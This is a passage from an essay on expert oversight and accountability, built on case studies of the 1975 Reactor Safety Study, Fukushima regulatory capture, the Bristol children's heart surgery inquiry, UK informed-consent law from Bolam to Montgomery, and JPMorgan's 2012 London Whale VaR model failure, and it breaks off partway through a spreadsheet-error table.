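Few people read the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's full *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), but far more read its 12-page executive summary, which compared reactor accidents with fires, air crashes, hurricanes and meteorites. The summary put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 people or more, with 100 plants running, at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite hitting an American town and killing 1,000 people.

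The comparison was arithmetically correct but easy to misread, because it concerned only the worst accidents. According to the same summary, a meltdown of some kind was 5,000 times more likely than the meteorite strike, although the team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody.

The comparison also left out cancer. According to a footnote, the charts counted only people who died soon after an accident, because the team had no figures for later deaths from fires or explosions. Another table covered a rare accident, expected about once in 10,000 years across 100 reactors. The accident would cause about 170 cancers a year at first, and more over the following decades. An accident that eventually gave more than 1,000 people cancer was therefore roughly 100 times as likely as the meteorite. The team noted that these cancers would be hard to detect among the 17,000 the same population would get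 each year anyway.

Weighing a death next week against a cancer in twenty years requires a value judgment. The Reactor Safety Study's summary disclaimed any such judgment and said that "a broader segment of society" should decide what risk was acceptable. But it had already set the comparisons that society would use to decide. The NRC's press release repeated those comparisons and told people living near a plant that their chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in five billion a year.

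### The critics and the Lewis review

The UCS, which had recently taken part in the cooling hearings, criticised the draft in November 1974 together with the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. Gruss's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* reported their claim that the risk was more than 400 times greater than Rasmussen's team had calculated. They also complained that the study's limitations and uncertainties had "all dwindled and vanished" whenever officials summarised it for the public. The same month, the AEC's own regulatory staff sent Rasmussen many comments in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974) and suggested ways to explain and justify the results better.

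Morris Udall, who chaired a congressional committee on energy, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven specialists under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to review the study. It deliberately chose some past critics, some past defenders and some people who had taken no part in the dispute. Members included Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, and Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the utilities. By Goldman's reasoning, any fault that people with such different starting points agreed on deserved extra weight.

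Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the Reactor Safety Study honest and its method sound, and wanted the NRC to use the method more. Rasmussen's team had already used it to trace much of the meltdown risk in one common type of reactor to a valve problem, which the owners of the affected plants had dealt with.

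The group had much less confidence in the numbers. It could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but it was certain that the team had understated the uncertainty. The data were thin and some of the statistics were wrong. For example, an earthquake can break several systems at once, but the team used an incorrect formula for the chance of two systems failing together and forgot to allow for the number of pairs that might fail. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the uncertainty was larger than the study had stated.

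This finding did not support the critics' figure of 400 either. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's results were probably too pessimistic, and could be too optimistic by a factor of four at most. Von Hippel, however, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than experience alone had proved.

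Lewis and colleagues criticized the study most harshly for being hard to check, calling it "inscrutable". It had no index, many of its pages were not numbered consecutively, and following one calculation meant going from the main report to one appendix and then another. Errors survived in a document this hard to follow. For example, Rasmussen's team had written that radioactive strontium leaking into a smallish river after one kind of accident would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis's group redid the calculation with the study's own numbers and got ten times the limit.

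Rasmussen's team invited criticism of its draft and received about 90 letters, but it often answered defensively or not at all. Several reviewers asked it to label the deaths in its charts "early fatalities", and it never did. One company's reviewer counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and found 34 of them still in the final version. The group also had some sympathy for the NRC's staff. It observed that many of the comments came from people who offered neither evidence of an error nor a better analysis, and that sorting the useful ones from the rest took time. Most of the people competent to review the study properly worked for the reactor industry, where they might hesitate to speak freely.

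The UCS made the more serious charge that the team had been dishonest. It had obtained internal memos in which a team member described two ways to write about quality control in reactor construction. The team could look only for evidence that quality control worked, or it could use the faults that inspectors had found. He preferred the second, although he worried that readers would suspect the whole story was worse. The UCS alleged that the team then suppressed a section on quality control. The review group concluded overall that the study was an honest effort, but von Hippel dissociated himself from the group's discussion of this charge.

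### What the NRC withdrew

On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement that accepted the group's findings. The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable, and admitted that the peer review had been inadequate. It told its staff to send out the study only with a copy of the Lewis report, and to check which of their earlier decisions had relied on the study's numbers. It did not reject the whole study, and staff could still use the method to compare one design or accident path with another, where an error common to both matters less.

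Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The accident was weak evidence about the meltdown rate that Rasmussen's team had estimated, although it looked like a refutation. If US plants had by then run for about 400 reactor-years, the team's estimate implied a 2 per cent chance of at least one meltdown. A rate five times higher would have made it about 10 per cent. The accident therefore favoured the higher rate, but a single event cannot settle which rate is right. The team had also expected a melted core to break through the containment building eventually, which did not happen.

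The Three Mile Island accident did support one of the study's less famous findings, that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a good deal to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation gave these too little attention. The public argument had been about the total risk figure and the comparison with meteorites, rather than the detailed analysis that might have helped prevent the accident.

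The method remained in use after the dispute. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft of its next big risk study in 1989, it ordered a peer review of the study's methods and conclusions because it planned to base policy on them.

### Fukushima and the regulator that relied on the company

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded both the emergency generators that engineers had counted on as backup and much of the wiring. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

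The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that such a wave was possible. *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011) gives the company's estimates, which readers can compare with the levels at the plant.

| | Metres above sea level |
|---|---|
| Ground at the seawater pumps | 4 |
| 2008 estimate at the water intake | 8.4–10.2 |
| 2008 estimate at the intake for a repeat of the earthquake of the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 |
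| Ground at reactors 1 to 4 | 10 |
| Flood level on 11 March 2011 | 14 |
| 2008 estimate of how high the water could rise at reactors 1 to 4 | 15.7 |

According to a TEPCO chronology, the company treated these calculations as preliminary and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to reconsider how to assess tsunamis. In 2009 it briefed the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), on the earthquake of 869. But the head of NISA's earthquake-safety section said he first saw the company's highest estimates on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. A TEPCO spokeswoman replied that the findings had not been conclusive and that the government had not ordered immediate action even then.

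Japan's parliament set up its first independent inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012). The members interviewed 1,167 people and could demand documents. They concluded that NISA's lack of expertise had led to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates or share its outlook.

Official policy since at least 1991 had been to defer to the companies. That year, a government safety panel left measures against severe accidents to the operators because of their "technical competency" and "expertise". NISA also told the companies that they need not plan for a complete loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification. The inquiry had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this from NISA. For tsunamis, NISA adopted the civil engineers' method for estimating wave heights without checking that it was valid,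 although the power companies had helped to shape it. The society was therefore not fully independent when TEPCO put the question to it in 2008.

TEPCO also used arguments about probability to delay. The inquiry found that the company had used a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was unlikely. It had also argued that such calculations were too uncertain to base safety decisions on. A regulator with its own specialists could have pointed out that a calculation too uncertain to justify a sea wall could not justify going without one either.

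Ignorance explains only part of what NISA did. It had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the reactors could cut off all their electricity, and acting on that did not require much expertise in wave modelling. It let TEPCO postpone a review of earthquake and tsunami safety from 2009 to 2016. NISA also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, a conflict of interest much like the AEC's. NISA and the companies had told the public that reactors were safe, and both feared that admitting a new danger would lead to lawsuits and shutdowns. More experts would have helped NISA answer TEPCO's arguments, but it would still have needed an incentive to do so.

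### Objections to the cultural explanation

In the English version of the report, the inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He blamed habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority, and thought other Japanese people in the place of those responsible might well have done the same.

Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, called this "the ultimate cop-out", because if culture explains what people do, nobody has to take responsibility. *Ineligible corporate governance* (2012), a letter in The Japan Times, disagreed with him and took Kurokawa to mean that Japan lacked the corporate governance it needed to run nuclear plants. Curtis also doubted that it was especially Japanese for officials to put their organisation before the public. *Culturalism* (2012) quotes him as writing that if this was Japanese culture,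 "then we are all Japanese".

The sociologist Jeffrey Broadbent noticed that the Japanese version of the report did not put the ultimate blame on culture (*Re: Telling foreigners Japanese culture caused Fukushima*, 2012). In the same online discussion, Nitta (2012) praised the report's analysis of institutions but wanted more on the responsibility of individuals. Kasza (2012) suggested waiting to hear which specific habits Kurokawa had in mind.

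The objection matters for accountability because a forum cannot question a culture or impose consequences on it. Kurokawa had written that the aim was to learn and not to lay blame, which may have encouraged witnesses to talk, but that approach did not establish who had decided to wait. Lewis and colleagues did not have this difficulty because they were judging a document. Some of the answers came later from prosecutors, although the courts acquitted the former TEPCO executives on trial. In *TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama (2026) describes how the criminal investigation and trials revealed that TEPCO's managers had put off tsunami measures, and concludes that managers should not ignore their engineers without a valid reason when lives are at stake.

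### Finding experts for the public

The Americans who doubted the Reactor Safety Study included physicists and engineers who could redo its calculations. They needed a text they could follow, an honest account of the uncertainty and replies to their objections, all of which the NRC could have provided without hiring anyone. Openness would have helped in Japan too, because NISA neither published its tsunami evaluations nor kept records of them, so seismologists outside the government could not object. But publishing the 15.7-metre figure would not have given NISA staff who could judge the model behind it. The agency would still have had to ask TEPCO, or engineers close to TEPCO, whether the estimate was good enough to act on. A government without its own specialists would be in the same position with an AI company's risk report.

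The inquiry's members recommended a permanent parliamentary committee, with independent expert advisers, to supervise the regulator. They also wanted the regulator to publish minutes of its meetings with the companies. In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a new authority outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Recruiting its staff was harder. A regulator can hire from the industry, where most of the knowledge is, but people who have spent their careers there may share its assumptions. The inquiry proposed exchanging staff with foreign regulators, which would bring in specialists who had never worked for a Japanese power company.

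## Children's heart surgery at Bristol and who may judge doctors

The Bristol Royal Infirmary, a teaching hospital in south-west England, employed many people who could judge its heart surgeons, whereas Japan's nuclear regulator lacked specialists who could check a power company's claims. Several of the Bristol staff thought that too many babies were dying. The anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin began raising concerns about the deaths soon after he arrived in 1988, but the hospital did not stop the most complex heart operations on children until 1995.

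### The operations and the death rates

From 1984 the government funded Bristol as one of a few specialist centres for open-heart surgery on babies under a year old. Two surgeons, James Wisheart and Janardan Dhasmana, did the operations and also operated on adults. The children's cardiologists, who diagnose heart disease and treat it without surgery, worked at another hospital several hundred yards away, up a steep hill. They could take little part in operations or in the intensive care that followed.

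Ian Kennedy, a professor of health law, led the public Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry from 1998 to 2001. Its report, *Learning from Bristol* (2001), estimated that 30 to 35 more babies under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English centre. The estimate is statistical, so nobody can say which babies would have lived at another hospital. In five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, Bristol's death rate was roughly double the rate elsewhere. Bristol did not improve in these years, though other centres improved a good deal.

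The inquiry also asked teams of doctors and nurses to review the notes of 80 children. They judged the care less than adequate in 30 per cent of cases, and in 9 per cent they thought better care might have changed the outcome. They seldom traced a problem to one person's mistake, and more often found late operations, disorganised intensive care and poor communication between the two sites. Most of the 1,827 children who had heart surgery at Bristol between 1984 and 1995 were still alive in 2001.

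The surgeons kept logs of their own operations, sent their results to a national register and received the UK averages in return. The table compares death rates for babies under one, taken from the hospital's own reports and tables, with the available UK figures.

| Period | Bristol | UK |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1989 | 32.2% | 21.2% |
| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% (for 1984–1987) |
| Annual report for 1989/90 | 37.5% | 18.8% |
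| 1990 | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| 1991 | 30% | 15.8% (for 1990) |

The annual reports went round the hospital, but nobody had a duty to act on them. Parents saw little or nothing of the figures.

### Bolsin's warnings

Bolsin noticed that operations took longer than those he had watched at the Brompton Hospital in London, and that children spent longer on the bypass machine, which does the work of the heart and lungs during surgery. He raised his concerns with Cedric Prys-Roberts, the professor of anaesthesia, who told him to keep a record. In the summer of 1990 he spoke to Brian Williams, who chaired the anaesthetists' division. Williams recalled that Bolsin had no data at the time.

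In August 1990 Bolsin wrote to John Roylance, a radiologist who was about to become the hospital trust's chief executive. Bolsin mainly complained about a misleading statement in the hospital's application for self-governing status, but he added that the death rate for babies was "one of the highest in the country". Roylance telephoned him about the application but did not look into the deaths. According to Bolsin, Wisheart then called him in and rebuked him for telling outsiders. Wisheart denied the meeting took place, but Williams remembered that the letter had annoyed him.

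In 1991 Bolsin drafted the minutes of a meeting on the surgical results and wrote that people had thought the death rate was reaching "crisis proportions". A fellow anaesthetist, Sally Masey, told him not to circulate them. Bolsin said that Peter Baskett, president of the national anaesthetists' association and an anaesthetist at the same hospital, advised him to keep his head down.

To get better evidence, Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, then tabulated the results for 233 children who had open-heart surgery in 1991 and 1992. Over the next two years, Bolsin took his concerns to more people.

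| When | Whom he told | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1992 | Kathleen Orchard, manager of surgery | Understood him to have a "worry", not a serious concern |
| Early 1993 | John Farndon, professor of surgery | Told him to check the data and share them with the heart team |
| November 1993 | John Vann Jones, head of cardiac services | Questioned the figures for one type of operation and asked him to check them |
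| December 1993 | Jane Ashwell, Department of Health | Explained the formal procedure for disputes between doctors and contacted Farndon |
| April 1994 | Janet Maher, Orchard's successor | Told him to talk to the surgeons and to the head of anaesthesia |
| July 1994 | Peter Doyle, Department of Health | Filed the data unread, but wrote to the hospital asking for reassurance |

Vann Jones had a point, because Bolsin had misclassified four deaths. The inquiry found Bolsin's data otherwise broadly accurate, and observed that he had collected them to start a discussion, not to publish them. A day or two after Bolsin and Vann Jones spoke, Wisheart visited Vann Jones with figures of his own.

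Bolsin also made a tactical mistake. Several colleagues urged him to show his figures to the two surgeons, but he did not because he feared losing access to the records. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry sympathised with his reluctance to approach Wisheart, one of the most powerful people in the hospital. It was less sure why he had not approached Dhasmana, who was openly critical of his own results.

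Other doctors did no better when they raised the subject. At a meeting in January 1994, the intensive care specialist Stephen Pryn used his own rough count to question Wisheart's figures. Wisheart and a cardiologist told him his data must be rubbish, because he had counted children over one having an operation that they said the unit did only on babies. That April the head of anaesthesia, Christopher Monk, took Wisheart, Bolsin and another worried surgeon out to dinner so that they could talk freely, but the conversation turned to football. Three days later Wisheart reported to the hospital's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children.

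The dispute reached a crisis over Joshua Loveday, who was 18 months old and due to have an arterial switch, an operation that moves the two main arteries to their proper places on the heart. Dhasmana had stopped doing switches on newborns after repeated deaths, but his results with older children were within the acceptable range. On 11 January 1995, the evening before the operation, nine doctors met, agreed to consider only clinical factors, and found no clinical reason to cancel it. Bolsin still objected, on what Wisheart remembered as institutional grounds. Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an independent review of the service but did not tell the others at the meeting. Nobody told Joshua's parents about the meeting.

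Joshua died after the operation. Doyle wrote to Roylance that further heart surgery on babies would be extremely inadvisable, and Roylance brought in two specialists from other hospitals. They visited for a day in February and concluded that the results were a problem, although they found the available data weak. The hospital postponed complex operations or sent children elsewhere until a new surgeon arrived in May.

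### Why the figures did not lead to action

Wisheart usually explained the gap by saying that Bristol treated unusually sick children. This was reasonable in principle, because a surgeon who takes harder cases will lose more patients without being less skilled. But the inquiry's statisticians found that differences between patients did not account for the gap. Alan Bryan, another Bristol heart surgeon, described a habit of attributing poor results to the severity of the cases instead of trying to improve the results.

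The surgeons also expected to get better with practice. Leslie Hamilton, a surgeon who advised the inquiry, thought any unit in the late 1980s would have persevered in the hope of improvement. Dhasmana went to Birmingham to watch a more successful surgeon, returned there for more training, and stopped doing switch operations on newborns when his results did not improve. Surgeons do improve with practice, but that is a poor defence if nobody has decided beforehand how many deaths would show that the learning has failed.

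The small number of operations made it easier for Bristol's doctors to wait. In an example with invented figures, one baby in five dies after a certain operation nationally, and a hospital that operates on 40 babies a year loses 12 instead of the expected 8. A hospital of average quality would lose 12 or more about 9 per cent of the time by chance. Over three years, it would lose 36 or more out of 120 less than 1 per cent of the time. The inquiry's statisticians said that Bristol's doctors would have found a significant difference if they had pooled three years of their own results in this way. However, national figures took about 18 months to arrive, and by the time they gave cause for alarm, the hospital had good results from 1990, which the doctors took for a turning point.

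Roylance insisted that clinical matters were for clinicians. He believed this freed doctors to look after patients, as did many hospital managers at the time. In the summer of 1994 the anaesthetists drafted a joint letter about an "unacceptably high mortality" in newborn switch operations. Monk said he took it to Roylance, who told him the doctors must sort the matter out themselves. Roylance remembered neither the letter nor the conversation.

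When Roylance needed medical advice about heart surgery, he asked Wisheart, who was both the hospital's medical director and its senior heart surgeon. In 1992, when a health service official passed on a worried parent's question, Wisheart drafted the reply. In 1994 he advised Roylance to tell the Department of Health that the trouble was limited to one type of operation. In Bovens's terms, Wisheart was the actor, and he was advising Roylance, the forum, about his own conduct. The NHS had a procedure for reporting a doctor to three senior colleagues, but it was meant mainly for doctors who were ill, and Wisheart at one time held two of the posts from which the three were drawn.

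People outside the hospital had some of the figures too. In July 1992 Terence English, a heart surgeon who had just finished a term as president of the Royal College of Surgeons, looked again at a table in which Bristol had the worst results of any centre. He said he raised the death rates with Norman Halliday, the medical secretary of the group that advised ministers on funding specialist centres, but Halliday remembered a concern about how few operations Bristol did. The group voted to end Bristol's special funding without hearing about the deaths, and the surgery continued.

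Halliday said he had no means of analysing death rates. The advisory group thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were watching the quality of care, and the college thought the advisory group or the hospital was. The inquiry concluded, "No one was doing it." The Department of Health had held national records of hospital deaths since the early 1990s but had not thought to use them to compare hospitals.

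### Club culture and individual blame

The inquiry described a "club culture" at Bristol, in which a few long-serving people held most of the power and others, including nurses, were outsiders. Two senior theatre nurses, Kay Armstrong and Mona Herborn, were so unhappy about the switch operations that they stopped assisting at them, which they saw as the only way to make their views known. A nurse manager, Fiona Thomas, felt able to criticise the organisation of intensive care only when the two outside specialists came in 1995.

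The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report Summary* (2001) says that it is "not an account of bad people". The staff had worked hard, often with too few nurses and cardiologists. But shortages did not explain the deaths, because other centres had the same shortages and better results. The inquiry panel thought that much of its criticism depended on hindsight, though not its criticism of the poor teamwork.

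Kennedy's panel held individuals responsible, which critics said the chairman of the Fukushima inquiry had failed to do. It criticised five people at the hospital by name, including Wisheart, Dhasmana and Roylance, and three outside it (Halliday, Doyle and English). It said that Wisheart had misled the board about his results, and it faulted Dhasmana for not telling Joshua Loveday's parents about the meeting. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, had already struck Wisheart and Roylance off the medical register in 1998 and barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years.

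The panel decided that Bolsin had not always acted wisely but had been right to persist. It added that the whistleblower law Parliament passed in 1998 would not have protected him if he had gone public. Congress and several US states have since had to decide how far to protect whistleblowers in AI companies.

### Changes to the regulation of doctors

The health secretary, Alan Milburn, responded to the inquiry in the House of Commons on 18 July 2001. He promised a new office to collect and publish results, and said that figures for surgery would have to allow for how ill the patients were (Hansard, 2001). He also promised a council to oversee the separate regulators of doctors, nurses and other health professions. The government had proposed this council a year earlier, so Bristol was not its only cause. The council began work in 2003 and could ask a court to overturn a regulator's decision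 if it thought the decision too lenient. Its successor is the Professional Standards Authority.

The government also changed who sat on the GMC. Doctors had dominated the council, and other doctors had elected most of them.

| From | Members | Lay members | Lay share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2003 | 104 | 25 | 24% |
| July 2003 | 35 | 14 | 40% |
| January 2009 | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| January 2013 | 12 | 6 | 50% |

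The move to equal numbers owed at least as much to the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients. In 2004 the judge who led the inquiry into his crimes criticised the GMC for putting doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety. The 2009 reform also ended elections, so doctors on the council were no longer chosen by the doctors they regulated.

It is hard to tell how much difference the lay members make. The GMC that punished the Bristol doctors in 1998 still had a large majority of doctors, and lay members could not have intervened earlier unless someone had sent them the figures. Kennedy's panel feared that a few lay people among many professionals would give "the appearance of public involvement without any real substance". Equal numbers reduce that danger, since doctors can no longer outvote everyone else. Lay members may still rely on the doctors when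 a case depends on surgical technique, though patient activists in drug trials have shown that lay people can learn a great deal of science. They need less help with questions of value, such as how much risk to patients should lead the GMC to suspend a doctor.

### Whether publishing surgeons' results helps patients

Heart surgeons had started to compare their results before the inquiry reported. From April 1997 their professional society collected results for each surgeon, and its president was to question anyone whose results fell outside set limits. The public had to wait until 2005, when the Guardian published individual heart surgeons' death rates after using the new Freedom of Information Act. The health inspectorate put results on a website the next year, and in 2013 the NHS in England began to publish results for surgeons in other specialties.

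Supporters of publishing surgeons' death rates expect poor surgeons to improve or stop operating, and patients to choose better ones. The main objection is that surgeons can improve their published rates by turning away the sickest patients. Statisticians try to remove this incentive by estimating how many deaths to expect given the patients' ages and illnesses. A surgeon who loses four patients when the average surgeon would have lost five of the same patients has done well, even if a colleague with healthier patients lost only two. But no formula includes everything a surgeon can see at the bedside, so surgeons still have some incentive to refuse risky patients.

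New York State has published death rates for heart bypass operations since the early 1990s. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the rate, adjusted for patients' illnesses, had fallen by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992. Deaths also fell substantially in Massachusetts, which did not publish such rates, so publication may not explain the whole decline. In 2003 the economist David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published results, with those in other states. They found that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients had done worse.

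English evidence is more encouraging. In 2007 the surgeon Ben Bridgewater and colleagues examined about 25,000 bypass operations in north-west England between 1997 and 2005, before and after publication. The death rate fell from 2.4 to 1.8 per cent, although patients were on average at higher risk by the end. Surgeons had not operated on fewer high-risk patients. The study had no comparison region, so it cannot show that publication caused the fall, and it could not count patients who were never referred for surgery. Dranove's study had a comparison group and followed heart patients whether or not they had surgery, so it is better evidence on whether surgeons avoid high-risk patients, but it comes from the American system, where hospitals compete for patients.

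Publishing the figures would probably have helped at Bristol, where the difference in death rates was large and lasted for years. Publication is less useful for ranking individual surgeons. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year with a true death rate of 2 per cent will have four or more deaths in about one year out of seven by luck alone. Published figures are therefore better used as a reason to ask questions, as Bolsin had wanted to use his, than as a verdict.

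### From Bolam to Montgomery

When patients sued for negligence, British courts for decades mostly let other doctors set the standard for judging a doctor's decision. In 1957 a psychiatric patient, John Bolam, sued a London hospital after electroconvulsive therapy left him with fractures. The doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant or warned him of the danger. Bolam lost after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors would disagree.

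A good argument for the Bolam test is that judges have no medical training and so should not choose between two respectable schools of medicine. But the test also let a profession excuse a bad habit if enough of its members shared it.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, limited the test in Bolitho (1997). A doctor had failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, whose heart then stopped. The main question was whether a competent doctor who had come would have put a tube into his windpipe, and the experts disagreed. The boy's family also lost their case. But isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* records that the Lords held a doctor can be negligent despite supporting professional opinion if a judge is not satisfied that the opinion is reasonable or responsible. The opinion had to have a logical basis. However, a judge would "very seldom" be right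 to reject a competent expert's genuine view, according to a passage quoted in Timms' *Clinical Negligence*, a law firm's guide.

Bolitho was about diagnosis and treatment, not about whether doctors could also decide what to tell patients. In the earlier case of Sidaway (1985), most of the Lords had applied the Bolam test to warnings about risk, with some qualifications. One was that a doctor should answer a patient who asked directly about risks. This qualification gave the least protection to patients who knew the least, because they could not ask about dangers they had never heard of.

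Nadine Montgomery's case changed the rule. In 1999 Montgomery, who has diabetes, was expecting a baby in Lanarkshire, Scotland. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and she had a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would stick during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her. The doctor's policy was to withhold this risk because most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean, which the doctor thought was against their interests. The shoulders did stick, and the baby was born with severe disabilities.

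In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the mother. It held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make a patient aware of any material risk in a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The probability of a risk does not by itself determine whether it is material. In an Australian case that the judges cited, a risk of blindness in one eye mattered more because the patient was already blind in the other.

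The judges reasoned that doctors learn from medical training how likely a complication is, but not how much a patient should mind it. Douglas makes a similar point about toxicologists. Doctors who disagree about what to tell patients may differ only in how much they respect those patients.

The court considered several objections, including that some patients would rather trust their doctors, that consultations are too short and that doctors would practise defensively. It answered that patients may decline to hear about risks, and that hurried doctors are the ones who most need a legal duty to stop and talk. It conceded that the outcomes of lawsuits would be harder to predict. Doctors can still withhold information that would seriously harm a patient's health, but not to prevent a choice they think unwise. They can also treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without discussing the risks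 first. They do not meet their duty by overwhelming a patient with technical detail.

Eight years later, in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors decide which alternative treatments are reasonable, provided a responsible body of doctors supports their judgment. Mr McCulloch, 39, went to hospital with chest pains and died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. His family argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. She had thought them inappropriate because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of inflammation around the heart. The family lost because a responsible body of doctors supported her view, although some doctors would have prescribed the drugs.

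After the two rulings, the law divides the questions as follows.

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| What is wrong with the patient, and how likely is each complication? | The doctor, by professional standards |
| Which treatments are reasonable for this patient? | The doctor, if a responsible body of doctors would agree |
| Must the doctor mention a risk or a reasonable alternative? | The court, by what would matter to the patient |
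| Which of the reasonable treatments, if any, to accept? | The patient |

Under Montgomery, therefore, the medical profession no longer decides what patients are entitled to know, but it still decides questions of diagnosis and treatment. The judges in McCulloch gave the example of a doctor who considers ten possible treatments and rules out six with the support of other doctors. The patient has a right to hear only about the remaining four. The court feared that a wider duty would make doctors describe treatments they thought inappropriate, overload patients with information and leave doctors unsure what the law required. These are strong practical reasons, but the two kinds of question overlap, because a doctor may rule out a treatment partly because its side effects seem to outweigh its benefits. The patient might weigh them differently, but will never learn that there was a choice.

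## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss and the bank examiners on site

In 2012 a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost about $6.2 billion. The unit had built the model that measured its own risk, much as the surgeons at Bristol had kept the logs that supplied the figures on their results. About 65 federal examiners worked inside the bank with a legal right to see its records, but they did not look closely at the trades until newspapers reported on the trading.

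Two long reports describe what happened. A task force of the bank's managers published one in January 2013. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under Senators Carl Levin and John McCain, published the other that March, after reading the bank's emails and interviewing its examiners.

### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If a portfolio's one-day VaR at the 95 per cent level is $100 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 20.

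A simple way to calculate VaR is to take the price changes on each of the last 100 trading days, work out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each, and rank the results. The VaR is roughly the fifth-worst loss. If the five worst losses were $300 million, $180 million, $140 million, $110 million and $100 million, the VaR is $100 million. It would still be $100 million if the worst loss had been $3 billion, because the sizes of the four larger losses don't affect the result. The method also misses any danger that did not affect prices during those 100 days.

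Banks use VaR to set limits. A unit that exceeds its limit must reduce its positions or persuade someone senior to raise the limit. The limits help people who do not understand the trades. A director who could not explain a credit derivative can still see that $132 million is more than $95 million, but has to trust the model that produced the $132 million figure.

Regulators rely on the same models, because international rules since the late 1990s have let large banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. As a safeguard, banks must compare the model's forecasts with their actual gains and losses, which is called back-testing. If daily results follow a bell curve and a model's 95 per cent VaR is half the true figure, losses will exceed it about one day in five instead of one in 20. A few weeks of honestly reported results should therefore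 be enough to raise suspicion.

### The trades and the new model

The unit, called the Chief Investment Office, invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also bought and sold credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a company defaults. In late 2011 the unit made about $400 million when American Airlines went bankrupt.

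The bank's management then wanted the unit to use less capital. Closing the positions would have been expensive, so the traders added new ones that were supposed to offset the old. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. According to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses*, the trades became too large to unwind easily, and the trader Bruno Iksil was nicknamed the "London Whale" because of the size of his positions.

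In January 2012 the unit broke its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The unit's staff expected to need the higher limit only briefly, because a new model was about to lower the reported risk. The Senate subcommittee found that when the model took effect on 27 January, the unit's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach although the traders had not reduced the portfolio.

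The unit had good reasons to want a new VaR model, since its staff thought the old one overstated the risk and new capital rules were coming. But the man who built the replacement had never built a VaR model before, and he reported to the traders whose risk it would measure.

The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the unit, approved the model after little back-testing and relied heavily on results the unit supplied. The group knew that staff ran the model by copying figures by hand between spreadsheets. It gave its approval on the understanding that the unit would automate this work, but the unit never did. The unit wanted approval quickly because of the breach, and the model's builder was urged in an internal email to keep up the pressure on the reviewers. The bank's task force found some evidence that this pressure had made the reviewers hurry and more willing to overlook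 the flaws.

### The spreadsheet error

When the bank rechecked the model that May, it found an arithmetic error. A spreadsheet measuring movements in the price of credit insurance divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average.

Suppose a rate rises from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent, and the portfolio loses $12 million for each 1 per cent change in the rate's level.

| | Intended | In the spreadsheet |
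|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Divided by | average, 2.0 | sum, 4.0 |
| Measured movement | 10% | 5% |
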